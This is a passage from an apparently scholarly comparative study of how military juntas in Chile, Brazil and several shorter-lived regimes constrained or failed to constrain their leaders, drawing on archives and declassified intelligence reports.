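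The rules for choosing the candidate favoured Pinochet. The four commanders had to agree, and he was one of them, so they could not choose anyone else without his consent. If they disagreed, the National Security Council would choose by simple majority. Pinochet had one of its eight votes as president, and an army general on the junta had another. The president of the Supreme Court, the comptroller general and the chairman of the Council of State, an advisory body whose members Pinochet mostly appointed, also had one each. If those three supported him, he would win five to three even if the navy, the air force and the police all voted against him. In August 1988 the commanders chose Pinochet.

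The constitution also limited the junta, which could no longer amend it on its own authority. A new constitutional court had to review the laws that put the constitution's main provisions into effect, and in 1985 the court ruled that an independent electoral tribunal had to oversee the coming plebiscite.

In March 1981 Pinochet gave up his seat on the junta to a general under his command. He could replace that general at any time, so he still controlled the army's veto.

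### The dispute over who ruled

The usual view, that the regime became Pinochet's personal dictatorship, owes much to Arriagada, who later directed the campaign against Pinochet in the 1988 plebiscite. He traced Pinochet's rise to control of army promotions. He wrote that power moved from the armed forces to the junta and, at the same time, from the junta to the army's commander. Karen Remmer, an American political scientist, used the concentration of power in one man to explain why the regime lasted so long. The Chilean political scientist Carlos Huneeus argued that Pinochet had the army's support and benefited as time passed, although he accepted that the legislative commissions strengthened the junta.

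The best argument for this view seems to be Arturo Valenzuela's. An elected congress could at least vote against a president, but Pinochet had his own veto on the junta and could block any attempt by his colleagues to take back the powers they had given him.

Barros accepts that Pinochet controlled the executive and the army, but argues that the regime was never his personally because he could not make law alone or pick the other members of the junta. Barros sees "no empirical basis" for calling the junta a rubber stamp. He also objects to using Chile as evidence that one-man dictatorships last longer, which affects how researchers classify the regime in cross-national datasets.

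Barros at first accepted the usual view, but changed his mind as he read the regime's own papers in 1992 and 1993. He used the junta's legislative archive, which has more than 300 bound volumes of legal opinions, proposed amendments and reports on how far the commanders agreed about a bill. He also used the minutes of the junta's meetings, which are word-for-word transcripts of tape recordings. A librarian at Chile's Library of Congress repeatedly told him that she knew nothing of the minutes, though he later found a set in the library director's office. Before that, a retired official had lent him a private set, and Barros found that it was identical to the extracts he had already seen at the constitutional court.

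Transcripts like these are much better evidence than memoirs or rumour. They can show that a commander objected to a bill, which changes he demanded and whether he got them. They are much less useful for learning what happened before a meeting. A transcript of the December 1974 meeting, for example, would not show how Pinochet had persuaded Merino and Mendoza to sign before Leigh arrived. The commanders also knew their sessions were taped, so they may have kept threats and favours for private conversations.

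The Chilean archive is organised by law, and its volumes cover most of the laws the regime enacted. A bill that Merino killed may appear in the minutes but have no volume of its own. Argentina's CAL also kept files on bills that failed, so it is hard to calculate a failure rate from the Chilean archive to compare with Argentina's 23 per cent.

García Holgado, whose thesis Barros helped supervise, agrees with him. He argues that because nobody has produced evidence that Pinochet controlled the junta, it is reasonable to conclude that the junta limited him. This does not follow, because the minutes would contain little sign of Pinochet's control if the other commanders usually agreed with him or expected to lose. A better test is what happened when Pinochet badly wanted something and the other commanders opposed it.

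### Leigh's removal in July 1978

Leigh was Pinochet's most persistent opponent on the junta, and by 1978 their quarrel had become a power struggle, according to Country Studies' *Imposition of Authoritarian Rule*. On 24 July that year, Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza declared Leigh unfit for office and removed him. They replaced him with Fernando Matthei, an air force general then serving as Pinochet's health minister. Most of the air force's other generals left the service too.

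Leigh's three colleagues treated his disagreement with them as a form of incapacity, although he had not died, resigned or fallen ill. They were ruling on whether he was fit to vote, so they did not need his vote. The unanimity requirement therefore protected a commander only while the others recognised him as a member.

Leigh's removal is strong evidence that Pinochet dominated the junta. Pinochet got rid of the one commander who regularly opposed him and replaced him with a member of his own government. This also counts against at least the strong form of Barros's claim that Pinochet could not shape the junta's membership. But Pinochet could not have removed Leigh without Merino and Mendoza. Merino had sided with Leigh in the arguments over procedure, and if he had done so again, the removal would have had no legal cover and could have led to fighting between the services.

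Merino's reasons are uncertain. He may have shared the objection to Leigh's habit of bringing air force generals into political decisions. Letting Leigh go also put Merino at little risk. In the coalition model, expelling one partner leaves the remaining partners more exposed to each other, but here the air force kept its seat, its aircraft and its veto after Leigh was expelled. Matthei had the same protection from dismissal that Leigh was supposed to have had. Pinochet had gained a more agreeable colleague for the time being.

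### The secret police

In June 1974 the junta created the Dirección de Inteligencia Nacional (DINA), the secret police force that carried out much of the regime's killing and torture. DINA formally served the whole junta, but in practice its director, the army colonel Manuel Contreras, answered to Pinochet. Montes and Vial call it "Pinochet's political police". In September 1976 its agents murdered Orlando Letelier, a former foreign minister, with a car bomb in Washington. Montes and Vial, citing the truth commission set up by Chile's first elected government after the dictatorship, write that the military killed close to 3,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 disappeared.

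The unanimity rule was almost useless for restraining DINA. All four commanders had to sign the decree that created it, but Contreras, its director, did not need their signatures to have someone arrested or killed. The other commanders then could not abolish DINA by law unless Pinochet agreed. He agreed in August 1977, when the junta replaced it with another agency. American anger over Letelier's murder probably influenced him more than pressure from the navy or the air force.

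There is also little reason to think that the other commanders wanted to stop the repression. The air force had its own intelligence service, which tortured prisoners and made some of them disappear, and it competed with DINA for the same victims. Barros shows that before 1981, no institution could restrain the junta when its members agreed. His evidence about legislation does little to rebut the charge that Pinochet personally controlled the repression, because the orders for it never passed through a legislative commission.

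### The night of 5 October 1988

By the time of the plebiscite, only Pinochet and Merino remained of the original four commanders. Mendoza had resigned in 1985 after investigators linked the Carabineros to the murder of three communists, and Rodolfo Stange had replaced him. Pinochet lost the vote by 54.6 per cent to 43 per cent, a margin of about 840,000 votes in the nearly complete count that the Los Angeles Times (1988) published.

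Some of Pinochet's advisers had expected to lose the plebiscite and had prepared for it. *Oscars* (Kornbluh, 2013), a collection of declassified American documents, recounts a plan that an informant inside the regime later described to the CIA. The interior ministry would delay the results and announce a false lead for Pinochet. His supporters would celebrate in the streets, the opposition would react, and the army would use the clashes as an excuse to suspend the plebiscite. On the night of the vote, the government announced a lead for Pinochet and then stopped its hourly reports. But the Carabineros, according to the informant, refused an order to lift the cordon that kept crowds out of central Santiago, and the clashes did not happen.

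The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* is the fullest declassified account of what happened next. The government had cut the junta members off from the official count early in the evening, so they had to follow the opposition's figures. They met Pinochet in the presidential palace at 1:05 a.m. On his way in, Matthei told reporters that the "no" side appeared to have won, which the agency described as a deliberate attempt to limit Pinochet's options.

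Pinochet was furious and demanded extraordinary powers. He had a document ready for the others to sign, and he spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused. When Pinochet asked again, Matthei told him that he had had his chance as the candidate and lost. Stange refused next, and so did Humberto Gordon, the army general who held Pinochet's old seat. The agency did not report an answer from Merino. The tension was so high that one official present collapsed with the first signs of a heart attack.

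The agency marked this account as "not finally evaluated intelligence", and censors have removed the names of its sources. At least part of it seems to come from someone Matthei confided in, since it includes his remark that his mission was to "defuse the bomb". Matthei may have made himself look braver than he was. But his statement to the press was public, and the CIA's informant independently described a plan to annul the vote. Pinochet probably asked his colleagues for emergency powers and they refused, but the exact words are less certain.

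Pinochet's attempt already looked likely to fail when Matthei refused to join it, so the agency's conclusion that only the junta's refusal stopped him is too strong. The police had already spoiled the plan for street violence. The Reagan administration had warned the army, the junta and Pinochet not to cancel the vote, and hundreds of foreign observers were in the country. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, adds that regime officials had revealed the plan to American intelligence and to election monitors.

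Even so, the document Pinochet wanted the other commanders to sign supports Barros. A dictator who could ignore them would not have needed their signatures. After fifteen years in command of the army, Pinochet still asked an air force general for permission. Gordon's refusal is the most surprising of the three, because Pinochet could have dismissed him. It suggests that Pinochet could not count on his own generals to support an open breach of the constitution.

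The following evening Pinochet appeared on television in uniform, after a month in civilian clothes. Barros (2002), in *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*, quotes him telling Chileans that they had voted only on who would lead the next presidential term and had not changed the constitution. That constitution let him stay in office for another year and five months after his defeat.

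### Where the vetoes worked

These episodes are consistent with one another because Pinochet could use his existing powers alone but needed the other commanders' signatures to go beyond them. He could promote generals, direct DINA, appoint loyal officials below the rank of minister and run the government from day to day without a vote in the junta. His power in these matters came mostly from the army's size and the presidency, and the other commanders could do little except complain. For a new law, a constitutional change or emergency powers, he needed the agreement of these commanders, whom he could not dismiss alone and whose forces he did not command.

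The unanimity rule therefore protected whatever arrangement was already in place. In 1974 it helped Leigh and Merino defend their seats and their control of their own services. Afterwards it helped Pinochet, because they needed his agreement to take back any power he had gained. By the end of 1974 he held executive power with no time limit, and the promise to rotate had no legal force.

The veto also depended on a commander's willingness to use it and on his standing with the others. Leigh gave way over the presidential title when he was alone, and in 1978 he lost his vote. In 1988 three members refused Pinochet together, and his election loss gave them a justification. Pinochet was a strongman in the sense that his colleagues could neither outvote nor replace him. But they could still restrain him when he needed their consent, so "personal dictatorship" is too simple a description of the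 regime.

The commanders' protection from dismissal outlasted the junta. In 1974 the commanders had refused to let a president drawn from their own ranks remove them, and the 1980 constitution similarly restricted elected presidents. When Patricio Aylwin became president in March 1990, he could not dismiss Pinochet, who remained commander of the army until 1998.

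## Brazil's fixed terms and forced retirements

Pinochet commanded Chile's army for almost 25 years. Brazil's officers adopted rules in the mid-1960s that would have prevented a career like his. Generals had to retire after a set number of years, and each president had to leave office on a set date. The army held the presidency throughout, so the serious disputes were over which general should be president next.

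### How the generals chose a president

The senior commanders agreed on a general, and civilians then voted him into office. After 1967 these commanders had a formal body, the High Command of the Armed Forces. All five presidents were four-star generals. Congress held the vote at first and an electoral college did so later, with a majority certain to support the military's candidate. *Politics in Brazil Under Military Rule, 1964–1985* (2009), a chapter of the Cambridge History of Latin America, puts the word "elected" in quotation marks when it describes this vote.

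Brazilians had expected to elect Castelo Branco's successor themselves. They lost that chance after elections for governor in eleven states on 3 October 1965, when opposition candidates won Minas Gerais and Guanabara (the city of Rio de Janeiro). *The Military and Politics in Brazil* (Castro, 2000) describes how, three days after the vote, younger officers threatened to bring out the troops at the Vila Militar, the army's barracks in Rio. Costa e Silva, the army minister, calmed them with a promise that "we shall not turn back to the past". Castelo Branco then issued the Second Institutional Act, one of the decrees by which the regime overrode the constitution. It made the presidential election indirect and replaced the existing parties with two new ones, ARENA for the government and the MDB for the opposition.

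Costa e Silva, who had made himself the spokesman of the angry officers, became the next president. He ran unopposed in October 1966. In a body of 471, he received 294 votes, all from ARENA.

Koonings (2010), in *O “exército político” brasileiro*, considers the formal terms and the ritual of election the regime's most notable feature, and crucial to how important and visible its factions were. Because terms were fixed, every ambitious general knew when the next contest would come, so the army's quarrels tended to centre on the succession. In Chile, Pinochet had no end date before 1981, so generals had no such contest to prepare for.

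The military could also lose control of the succession. In April 1977, with the opposition growing, Geisel rearranged the electoral system so that an electoral college would approve his chosen successor, Figueiredo, and it did. The college's vote meant little while the generals agreed on a candidate, but Figueiredo did not push hard for any candidate of his own. According to Country Studies, the choice became a scramble for the college's votes, and in January 1985 the college elected a civilian from the opposition.

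### Planned and actual terms

| President | Planned term when he took office | Left office | Part in choosing his successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo Branco | April 1964 to January 1966 | March 1967 | Would have preferred someone else, but had to accept Costa e Silva |
| Costa e Silva | March 1967 to March 1971 | August 1969, through illness | None |
| Médici | October 1969 to March 1974 | March 1974 | Approved Geisel |
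| Geisel | March 1974 to March 1979 | March 1979 | Chose Figueiredo |
| Figueiredo | March 1979 to March 1985 | March 1985 | Backed nobody forcefully |

The standard presidential term rose from four years under the 1967 constitution to five in 1969 and six in 1977. Geisel was the first president to serve five years, and Figueiredo was the only one to serve six. Each change lengthened the next president's term but did not alter when the sitting president had to leave, which was what his rivals cared about most.

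Castelo Branco was the exception. He took office to complete the term of João Goulart, whom the coup had overthrown, and that term ran to 31 January 1966. Congress then passed an amendment that kept Castelo Branco in office until 15 March 1967. Alston and colleagues attribute the extension to an economy that was taking longer to stabilise than the government had planned, and to pressure from hard-liners and supporters of state-led industry. Because of the extension, he lost the support of conservative politicians and governors who had hoped to run for president themselves.

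Viana Filho (1975), in *O Governo Castelo Branco*, writes that the president had wanted an even shorter term, so that nobody could accuse him of trying to stay in power indefinitely. This is weak evidence of the president's motives by itself, because Viana Filho had been the head of Castelo Branco's civilian staff and then his justice minister, and he calls him certainly the greatest president the nation had known. Country Studies also states that Castelo Branco refused to stay beyond Goulart's term, which the dates contradict. He may well have been reluctant, but he remained in office more than a year longer than he was supposed to.

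Alston and colleagues describe Castelo Branco as a weak lame duck even after the extension, unable to stop Costa e Silva. In his last months he tried to constrain his successor by having Congress approve a new constitution to replace the institutional acts. Costa e Silva, under pressure from the hard-liners, suspended it after 21 months with the Fifth Institutional Act. The officers therefore had few scruples about breaking constitutional promises, but they still treated a president's time in office as limited.

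Médici's departure in March 1974 is probably the best evidence that the limit was real. He had dictatorial powers under the Fifth Act, the economy was growing by as much as 12 per cent a year, and his government had used Brazil's 1970 World Cup win to stir up patriotism. Hard-liners had good reason to want him to stay, because they were trying to stop Geisel, who belonged to the rival group around Castelo Branco's old supporters. Médici still left on the planned day, which few leaders in his position have done. He may simply not have wanted more time, and a president's private wishes are hard to establish.

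### Limits on a general's career

A limit on the presidency would have achieved less if a retiring president, or any other general, could have kept commanding troops for decades. In the older Brazilian army, some officers held general's rank for twenty years or more. These generals could place protégés in important commands, see them promoted, and call on them in a crisis, while politicians sought them out as allies.

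Castelo Branco's government set out to end this. In March 1965 an American army intelligence report, OACSI's *Possible Move to Force an Early Retirement of Gen KRUEL* (1965), described a bill about to go to Congress that would force some senior generals to retire early. Three of the four generals named in the report commanded field armies: Amaury Kruel of the Second Army, Joaquim Justino Alves Bastos of the Third and Octacílio Terra Ururahy of the First. Some people were trying to delay the law's effect until 1967, but the "revolutionary group" of officers wanted it to apply at once, so that men they considered "untrustworthy" would lose their influence.

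The report relies on a single source and describes a bill, not the final law, but it suggests that the reform was motivated by more than principle. A general retirement rule was a respectable way to remove particular rivals, and its supporters seem to have known exactly who would be retired first.

The law on military retirement followed in December 1965. According to most summaries, it limited an officer to twelve years as a general, with no more than four of those at four-star rank, whatever his age when he reached it.

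Forced retirement made it harder for generals to keep personal followings. A general who received his fourth star in March 1970, for example, would have to leave by March 1974, however popular he was. Any colonel who had attached himself to this general in the hope of promotion would need a new patron within four years, so he would have less reason to risk his career for the old one. A coup leader asks officers to take risks in return for what he can do for them later, and a general with eighteen months of service left can offer them little.

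A 1967 reform also made retirement less prestigious. Until then, a four-star army general automatically became a marshal when he moved to the reserve, which is why histories call Castelo Branco and Costa e Silva marshals. After the reform, generals could become marshals only in wartime.

The law also helped presidents. If nobody could hold four stars for more than four years, none of the four-star generals serving when Geisel began his five-year term could still be on active duty when it ended. Their retirements created vacancies every year, and the president had a large say in who filled them. Geisel also replaced several regional commanders with officers he trusted. The law stopped any general from building a rival power base, but without a fixed term for the president as well, it might have made a strongman more likely. Pinochet used promotions and retirements to strengthen his own position.

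### Why a rival faction might wait its turn

Amorim Neto and Acácio, in *Presidential Term Limits as a Credible-Commitment Mechanism*, argue that Brazil's term limits let two rival factions of the armed forces live with each other. The faction in power promised to leave on a known date, so the other had less reason to rebel in the meantime. Term limits in a dictatorship usually look worthless because the man they bind can change them. The paper treats Brazil's as a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can believe, normally because the person who made it would suffer for breaking it.

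Some invented numbers show how the bargain could work. Suppose the presidency is worth 10 to a faction that does not hold it. A coup would succeed six times in ten, and a failed one would cost the faction 10, since its members would lose their careers or go to prison. The average value of a coup is then

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the president leaves on time and the faction has an even chance of supplying the next one, waiting is worth 5. If he is certain to stay, waiting is worth nothing. The faction should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of his leaving is above 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 5 is 2, the value of not waiting. Each handover on schedule raises the faction's estimate of that chance, and an extension lowers it.

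A term limit reassures a rival faction only if the succession is also open. If the president can choose his successor, the other faction's chance of supplying the next president may drop from one in two to one in five. By the same calculation, waiting is then worth 2, no better than a coup, even if the president is certain to leave.

Amorim Neto and Acácio list three conditions that were together sufficient for the regime to adopt term limits. First, the armed forces decided in 1964 to stay in power for the long term, whereas their earlier interventions had been short. Second, a legalist tradition led them to keep a façade of constitutional government. Third, they were divided ideologically and politically. The first condition is the most persuasive. In 1945 and 1955 officers had quickly returned power to civilians, so they needed no rule about which general came next. Once they meant to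 stay, the losers of 1964 or 1967 could be shut out of power for years.

Brazil is the only case with all three conditions, so we cannot tell from it whether they are sufficient to produce term limits. They are not all necessary, because Argentina's commanders gave junta members three-year terms even though they had abolished Congress.

The argument also depends on there being two factions stable enough to make and keep a bargain. Castro, who draws on some 200 hours of recorded interviews with officers, including Geisel, describes the hard-liners and moderates as two orientations within a shared authoritarian outlook, and warns against treating them as organised groups. Nina Schneider goes further in a chapter of *1964*, edited by Green and Schpun (2018), arguing that the label "hard line" probably came from the press in August 1964 and that officers later adopted it when it helped them in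 their struggles for power. General Hugo Abreu had links to the hard-liner Frota in 1975 but moved towards a more liberal position before he died in 1979. Geisel, supposedly a moderate, justified torture in some cases.

If officers changed sides this often, term limits may have worked by giving many individual generals some hope for the next succession. An officer on the losing side in 1967 might find himself on the winning side in 1974 without anyone having promised him a turn, which could have made waiting more attractive. This explanation fits the evidence better than a bargain between two fixed camps.

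### What a count of tension events can prove

Amorim Neto and Acácio support their case with a new dataset of tension events between the military and the government from 1946 to 1985. It covers about eighteen years of elected government and the whole military regime, so the two can be compared. The dataset could be most helpful on timing. If term limits shifted the army's quarrels to the succession, tension should rise in the year or so before a president's term ended and fall after his successor took office.

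Any such count depends on what qualifies as an event. In October 1965 opposition candidates won elections, junior officers threatened to revolt, the army minister publicly criticised the elections, and the president issued a decree that gave the officers much of what they wanted. A researcher could record this as one event or as four. A simple total would also count a general's hostile interview the same as a garrison's mutiny, although only the mutiny could bring down a government.

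The meaning of "tension between the military and the government" also changed in 1964. Before the coup, it meant disputes between officers and an elected civilian. Afterwards the president was a general, and many of the disputes were between him and other generals. A lower count after the coup might mean that officers were getting on better, or only that the military had less reason to fight a government it already ran. From December 1968, censorship also kept the press from reporting some quarrels it would have covered in the 1950s.

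The comparison is also difficult to use as support for term limits because Brazil's presidents already had fixed terms before 1964, and the 1946 constitution barred them from serving two in a row. The army intervened in politics anyway. A military crisis drove Getúlio Vargas to suicide in 1954, General Henrique Lott staged a coup "in defence of legality" in 1955, and a coup removed Goulart in 1964. If tension did fall under military rule, something besides the term limit must have helped. The obvious candidate is the certainty after 1964 that the next president would be a general, which gave ambitious officers a reason to wait.

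A count of coups also misses any that didn't happen because the ruler's term was nearing its end. The dataset can make Amorim Neto and Acácio's account more or less plausible, but the best evidence for it must come from moments when someone had the motive and the means to break the rules.

### The two months of 1969

When Costa e Silva fell ill, the three service ministers replaced him as a junta and governed from 31 August to 30 October 1969. They were General Aurélio de Lira Tavares for the army, Admiral Augusto Rademaker for the navy and Márcio Melo for the air force. Costa e Silva had eighteen months of his term left, and the junta took over even though the constitution gave the office to his civilian vice-president, Pedro Aleixo.

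The three men could have tried to serve out the rest of the term, but the officer corps instead consulted its members about a new president. The most popular candidate among younger officers was General Afonso Albuquerque Lima, a nationalist who had resigned as interior minister when the government dropped development programmes for the poor north-east. He had only three stars, and the high command insisted on a four-star general. It chose Médici. Congress, which the regime had closed in December 1968, reopened in time to elect him, and Rademaker became his vice-president.

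Requiring the president to be a four-star general had much the same effect as the retirement law. It limited the contest to about a dozen of the most senior generals, all near the end of their careers, and kept out a younger man with a following in the barracks. Without it, Albuquerque Lima might have become president with the support of the junior ranks, and he would have owed the high command nothing.

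The officers shut out a civilian who had a clear legal right to the presidency, but they also did not let the army minister, Lira Tavares, become president after two months in charge. He may have been easy to restrain, since he shared power with two colleagues from the start and there is little sign that he wanted to keep it. The episode is fairly good evidence that senior generals expected to choose the president together. It is weaker evidence about term limits, because illness had ended the presidency early and nobody was trying to overstay.

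For Brazilian civilians, the orderly handover brought the worst years of the dictatorship. Castro calls 1968 to 1974 the regime's "lead years", when hard-liners held power almost unchallenged and repression was most aggressive.

### Frota's bid for the presidency

The 1977 crisis is a harder test, because General Sylvio Frota wanted the presidency and had headed the army ministry since May 1974. He strongly opposed Geisel's plan to relax military rule slowly, and the two had already clashed in 1976. After the metalworker Manoel Fiel Filho died in the custody of the army's repression centre in São Paulo, Geisel dismissed General Ednardo D'Ávila Mello, who commanded the Second Army there, and Frota objected.

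Frota planned to succeed Geisel in 1979. His precedent was Costa e Silva, who had used the same ministry and the same hard-line support to make Castelo Branco accept him as successor. On the morning of 12 October 1977, Geisel called Frota to a short meeting and dismissed him. Frota tried to gather the army's senior commanders at his ministry, but they went to the president instead. General Fernando Belfort Bethlem took over the ministry, and Figueiredo became president in March 1979.

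Unlike Castelo Branco, Geisel had placed trusted officers in the regional commands beforehand, so Frota had no troops to call on. Geisel also acted while he still had promotions to give, seventeen months before the end of his term. Castelo Branco had let his army minister become the spokesman of rebellious officers and then could not remove him.

The fixed term probably helped as well, though less directly. A president who sacks his strongest rival normally looks as if he is preparing to stay. But everyone expected Geisel to leave in March 1979, so the generals could side with him without fearing that they were making him president for life. A firm leaving date makes it less likely that a general will do what Galtieri did in Argentina in 1981, when he voted to remove President Viola and then took his place.

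Still, Geisel won the succession struggle by using the presidency against a rival, and he passed the office to his chosen successor, so the hard-liners did not get a turn. By the reasoning behind the term-limit bargain, this should have made them more tempted to rebel. Some did turn to violence, but to oppose the political opening rather than to take the presidency.

### The intelligence service and the succession

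Two of the five presidents, Médici and Figueiredo, had run the Serviço Nacional de Informações (SNI), the national intelligence service the regime created in 1964. Its chief reported to the president and collected information on politicians, officials and other officers. Because a dozen generals chose the next president, knowing what each of them wanted and had to hide was very useful. Médici had left the SNI for an army command some months before the generals chose him, but Figueiredo went almost straight from the service to the presidency.

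The armed services had their own intelligence agencies alongside the SNI. According to Castro, the army and air force set up theirs, the CIE and the CISA, in the late 1960s, and the navy reorganised its own, the CENIMAR. All three also took part in repression. The president could use the SNI to watch the services, but they could watch one another and probably him too. Chile's DINA answered to Pinochet alone, which made it more dangerous to the other commanders. The Brazilian system was no better for prisoners, since several agencies hunted and tortured opponents instead of one.

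Sitting presidents had less control over the succession than the SNI's record might suggest. Castro writes that only Geisel managed to choose his successor. Médici arguably did too, since he approved of Geisel, but Geisel also had help from his brother Orlando, the army minister, and from Figueiredo, who headed Médici's military staff. Castelo Branco lost the fight over his succession, Costa e Silva was too ill to take part in his, and Figueiredo hardly tried to choose a successor. Power passed from the moderates to the hard-liners in 1967 and back again in 1974, whereas one faction would have ruled for all five terms if presidents had regularly chosen their successors.

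Brazil's rules let the army's factions take turns in power, but the navy and air force got no turn and stayed roughly where they had been before the coup. The rules also did little to hold the army to account. In April 1981, a bombing exposed military men's direct involvement in terrorism against the political opening, and Figueiredo was too weak to punish them.

On the first test of survival, Brazil did better than Chile and at least as well as Argentina, since no president escaped the other generals' control for longer than his term. Its officers bent the rule that mattered most to them, the fixed term, only once, for Castelo Branco, and the regime outlasted both of the others. It is less certain how much of this the term limits explain. Koonings argues that nationalism, anti-communism and a strong compulsion to preserve the unity and hierarchy of the armed forces held the officers together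 despite their quarrels. Officers who cared that much about hierarchy might have removed an overstaying president even without a written date. With a date, they at least knew when he was overstaying, and the retirement law made it likely that most of the generals who had to judge him would not owe him for many years of favours.

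## Shorter case histories from Peru to Sudan

Brazil's officers had several safeguards, so it is hard to tell which ones restrained the presidents. Some shorter-lived regimes had only one of these safeguards, which makes them useful for comparison. In Peru (1962–63), Ecuador and Uruguay, the ruling group kept control of its head or replaced him. In Guatemala, Greece and Peru (1968–75), one officer escaped the control of the group that had brought him to power. In Sudan, the two partners commanded separate armies and went to war with each other. These seven cases were chosen for contrast, so they cannot show how common each outcome is.

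### Groups that kept control of their head

Peru's commanders overthrew President Manuel Prado on 18 July 1962, ten days before his term ended. In a message to the nation that day, the Junta Militar de Gobierno (1962) justified the coup by alleging electoral fraud. Time magazine called the new rulers "four Presidents". They were General Ricardo Pérez Godoy, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, and the heads of the three services: Nicolás Lindley López of the army, Juan Francisco Torres Matos of the navy and Pedro Vargas Prada of the air force. Archontology's *Peru*, a dated list of the country's rulers, lists all four as taking the title of President of the Junta on 20 July. Only Pérez Godoy, the most senior, carried out the duties of President of the Republic. The junta scheduled an election for 9 June 1963 and a handover for 28 July.

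Pérez Godoy soon behaved as if he were the only president. In early February 1963 the other three gave him a memorandum telling him to end his monthly television addresses and frequent press conferences, and to consult them on every decision of national importance. They also told him to stop issuing decree laws on matters that needed long study, and to move his family out of the presidential palace. He did everything except move out. On 28 February Lindley resigned in protest at Pérez Godoy's personal style of rule. The junta, the cabinet and other senior commanders met over the next two days, rejected Lindley's resignation and demanded that Pérez Godoy resign instead. According to Time, Torres Matos and Vargas Prada delivered the ultimatum around midnight, and Pérez Godoy refused to go. Soldiers surrounded the palace and escorted him out at 6:30 on the morning of 3 March. Lindley took his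 place, and the junta handed power to the election's winner, Fernando Belaúnde, on the promised day.

Lindley said that the commanders were defending collective rule, but policy probably mattered too. The CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1963) traced the quarrel to Pérez Godoy's reluctance to outlaw APRA, the popular party that the officers had staged their coup to keep out of power. It suggested that the election board had triggered his removal by approving APRA's candidates on 1 March. But Lindley had resigned the day before, so the approval cannot have started the crisis, though it may have hardened the other commanders against Pérez Godoy. They also did not ban APRA after removing him, and its leader came second in the June election. Pérez Godoy attributed his removal to his reforms, and his colleagues did cut the new taxes on fishing and high incomes within three weeks of removing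 him.

In Ecuador, the heads of the three armed services replaced General Guillermo Rodríguez Lara, the army ruler since February 1972, with a Supreme Council of Government on 11 January 1976. Admiral Alfredo Poveda of the navy presided, with General Guillermo Durán Arcentales representing the army and General Luis Leoro Franco the air force. They planned to restore civilian government by early 1978 but missed that date, and an elected president, Jaime Roldós, took office on 10 August 1979. The delay gave each of the three men more than a year longer to seize sole power, and none did. There is little sign that anyone tried, so the council never faced a hard test. The council also did not guarantee restraint toward Ecuadorians, and in October 1977 police killed striking workers at the Aztra sugar mill.

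Uruguay's officers kept an elected president and ruled through him. Juan María Bordaberry dissolved parliament on 27 June 1973 with the armed forces' support, and power passed to a council of more than twenty generals, admirals and air force brigadiers. The officers removed him on 12 June 1976, mainly because he wanted to abolish the traditional parties for good. Two civilians followed him as president, Alberto Demicheli for less than three months and Aparicio Méndez for five years. The most ambitious officer was General Gregorio Álvarez, who commanded the army for exactly one year from 1 February 1978. He became president on 1 September 1981, more than two years after giving up that command.

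By then the officers were on course to give up power, because about 57 per cent of voters had rejected their draft constitution in November 1980. Many Uruguayans suspected Álvarez of wanting to prolong his rule, but the service commanders agreed the terms of the military's exit with party leaders at Montevideo's Naval Club in August 1984. An election followed in November. Álvarez left office on 12 February 1985, and an elected government took over on 1 March. The officers had kept a close watch on their presidents, but they had also run a system of mass imprisonment and torture.

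### Officers who escaped their partners

In Guatemala, power-sharing lasted eleven weeks. Junior officers overthrew President Romeo Lucas García on 23 March 1982, after an election that many considered fraudulent. They installed a junta of General Efraín Ríos Montt, General Horacio Maldonado Schaad and Colonel Francisco Gordillo. On 9 June Ríos Montt forced the other two out, dissolved the junta and made himself president. All three were army men, so neither of his partners had the backing of a separate service. Under Ríos Montt, soldiers massacred thousands of Maya villagers. His defence minister, General Óscar Mejía Víctores, overthrew him on 8 August 1983 in a coup that killed one person, and then governed until an elected president took office in January 1986.

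Middle-ranking army officers seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967. The junta's three leaders were Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos, Brigadier Stylianos Pattakos and Colonel Nikolaos Makarezos. King Constantine attempted a counter-coup in December and fled when it failed, and Papadopoulos became prime minister. He then took over the defence ministry and later the foreign ministry, and in March 1972 he made himself regent for the absent king. In June 1973 he abolished the monarchy and became president. But he had left the army soon after becoming prime minister, and he depended on other officers to keep the troops loyal. That autumn he appointed a civilian prime minister and promised elections, which alarmed the hard-liners. On 17 November the army crushed a student uprising at the Athens Polytechnic. Eight days later Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, head of the military police, used tanks to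 remove Papadopoulos and met almost no resistance.

Peru's second junta, in 1968, abandoned the shared presidency of 1962. According to Time, the chiefs of all three services signed the first communiqué after the coup of 3 October, and General Juan Velasco Alvarado took the oath as president within hours. The commanders called themselves the Junta Revolucionaria (1968), and their first decree law was a statute for the new government. Archontology lists the junta as holding power only on 3 October. The services continued to share the cabinet. Air force officers, for example, usually held the ministries of labour and health. *A Decade of Military Policymaking in Peru* credits Velasco with skilfully managing the regime, which used "an image of a unified armed forces".

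The navy was less united behind Velasco than it appeared. Its officers supported some of his reforms and opposed others, and their most prominent spokesman was the navy minister, Vice Admiral Luis Vargas Caballero. Velasco forced him out in May 1974, so the navy's fixed place in the cabinet did not protect the minister it had chosen. By then Velasco was seriously ill and had lost a leg. On 29 August 1975 his prime minister, General Francisco Morales Bermúdez, declared from the southern city of Tacna that the armed forces had replaced him. The regional commanders agreed, and Velasco left without a fight. Histories often date the end of his rule to that day, but Archontology dates it to 30 August, when another one-day Revolutionary Junta preceded Morales Bermúdez's presidency.

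Fellow officers removed Ríos Montt, Papadopoulos and Velasco, so none of them was a strongman to the end. But the men who replaced them had not belonged to the small groups that first shared power. The power to remove the ruler had passed from his original partners to any officer who could win over the troop commanders.

### Sudan's two armies

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of militias in Darfur and West Kordofan. Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's ruler from 1989, built the force up partly for counterbalancing, which means keeping separate armed forces so that one can resist a coup by another. But when mass protests threatened his rule in April 2019, the commanders of the RSF and the regular army both turned against him. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who led the regular army, became head of a joint government of officers and civilians. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as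 Hemedti, became his deputy. On 25 October 2021 the two men pushed the civilians aside in a second coup.

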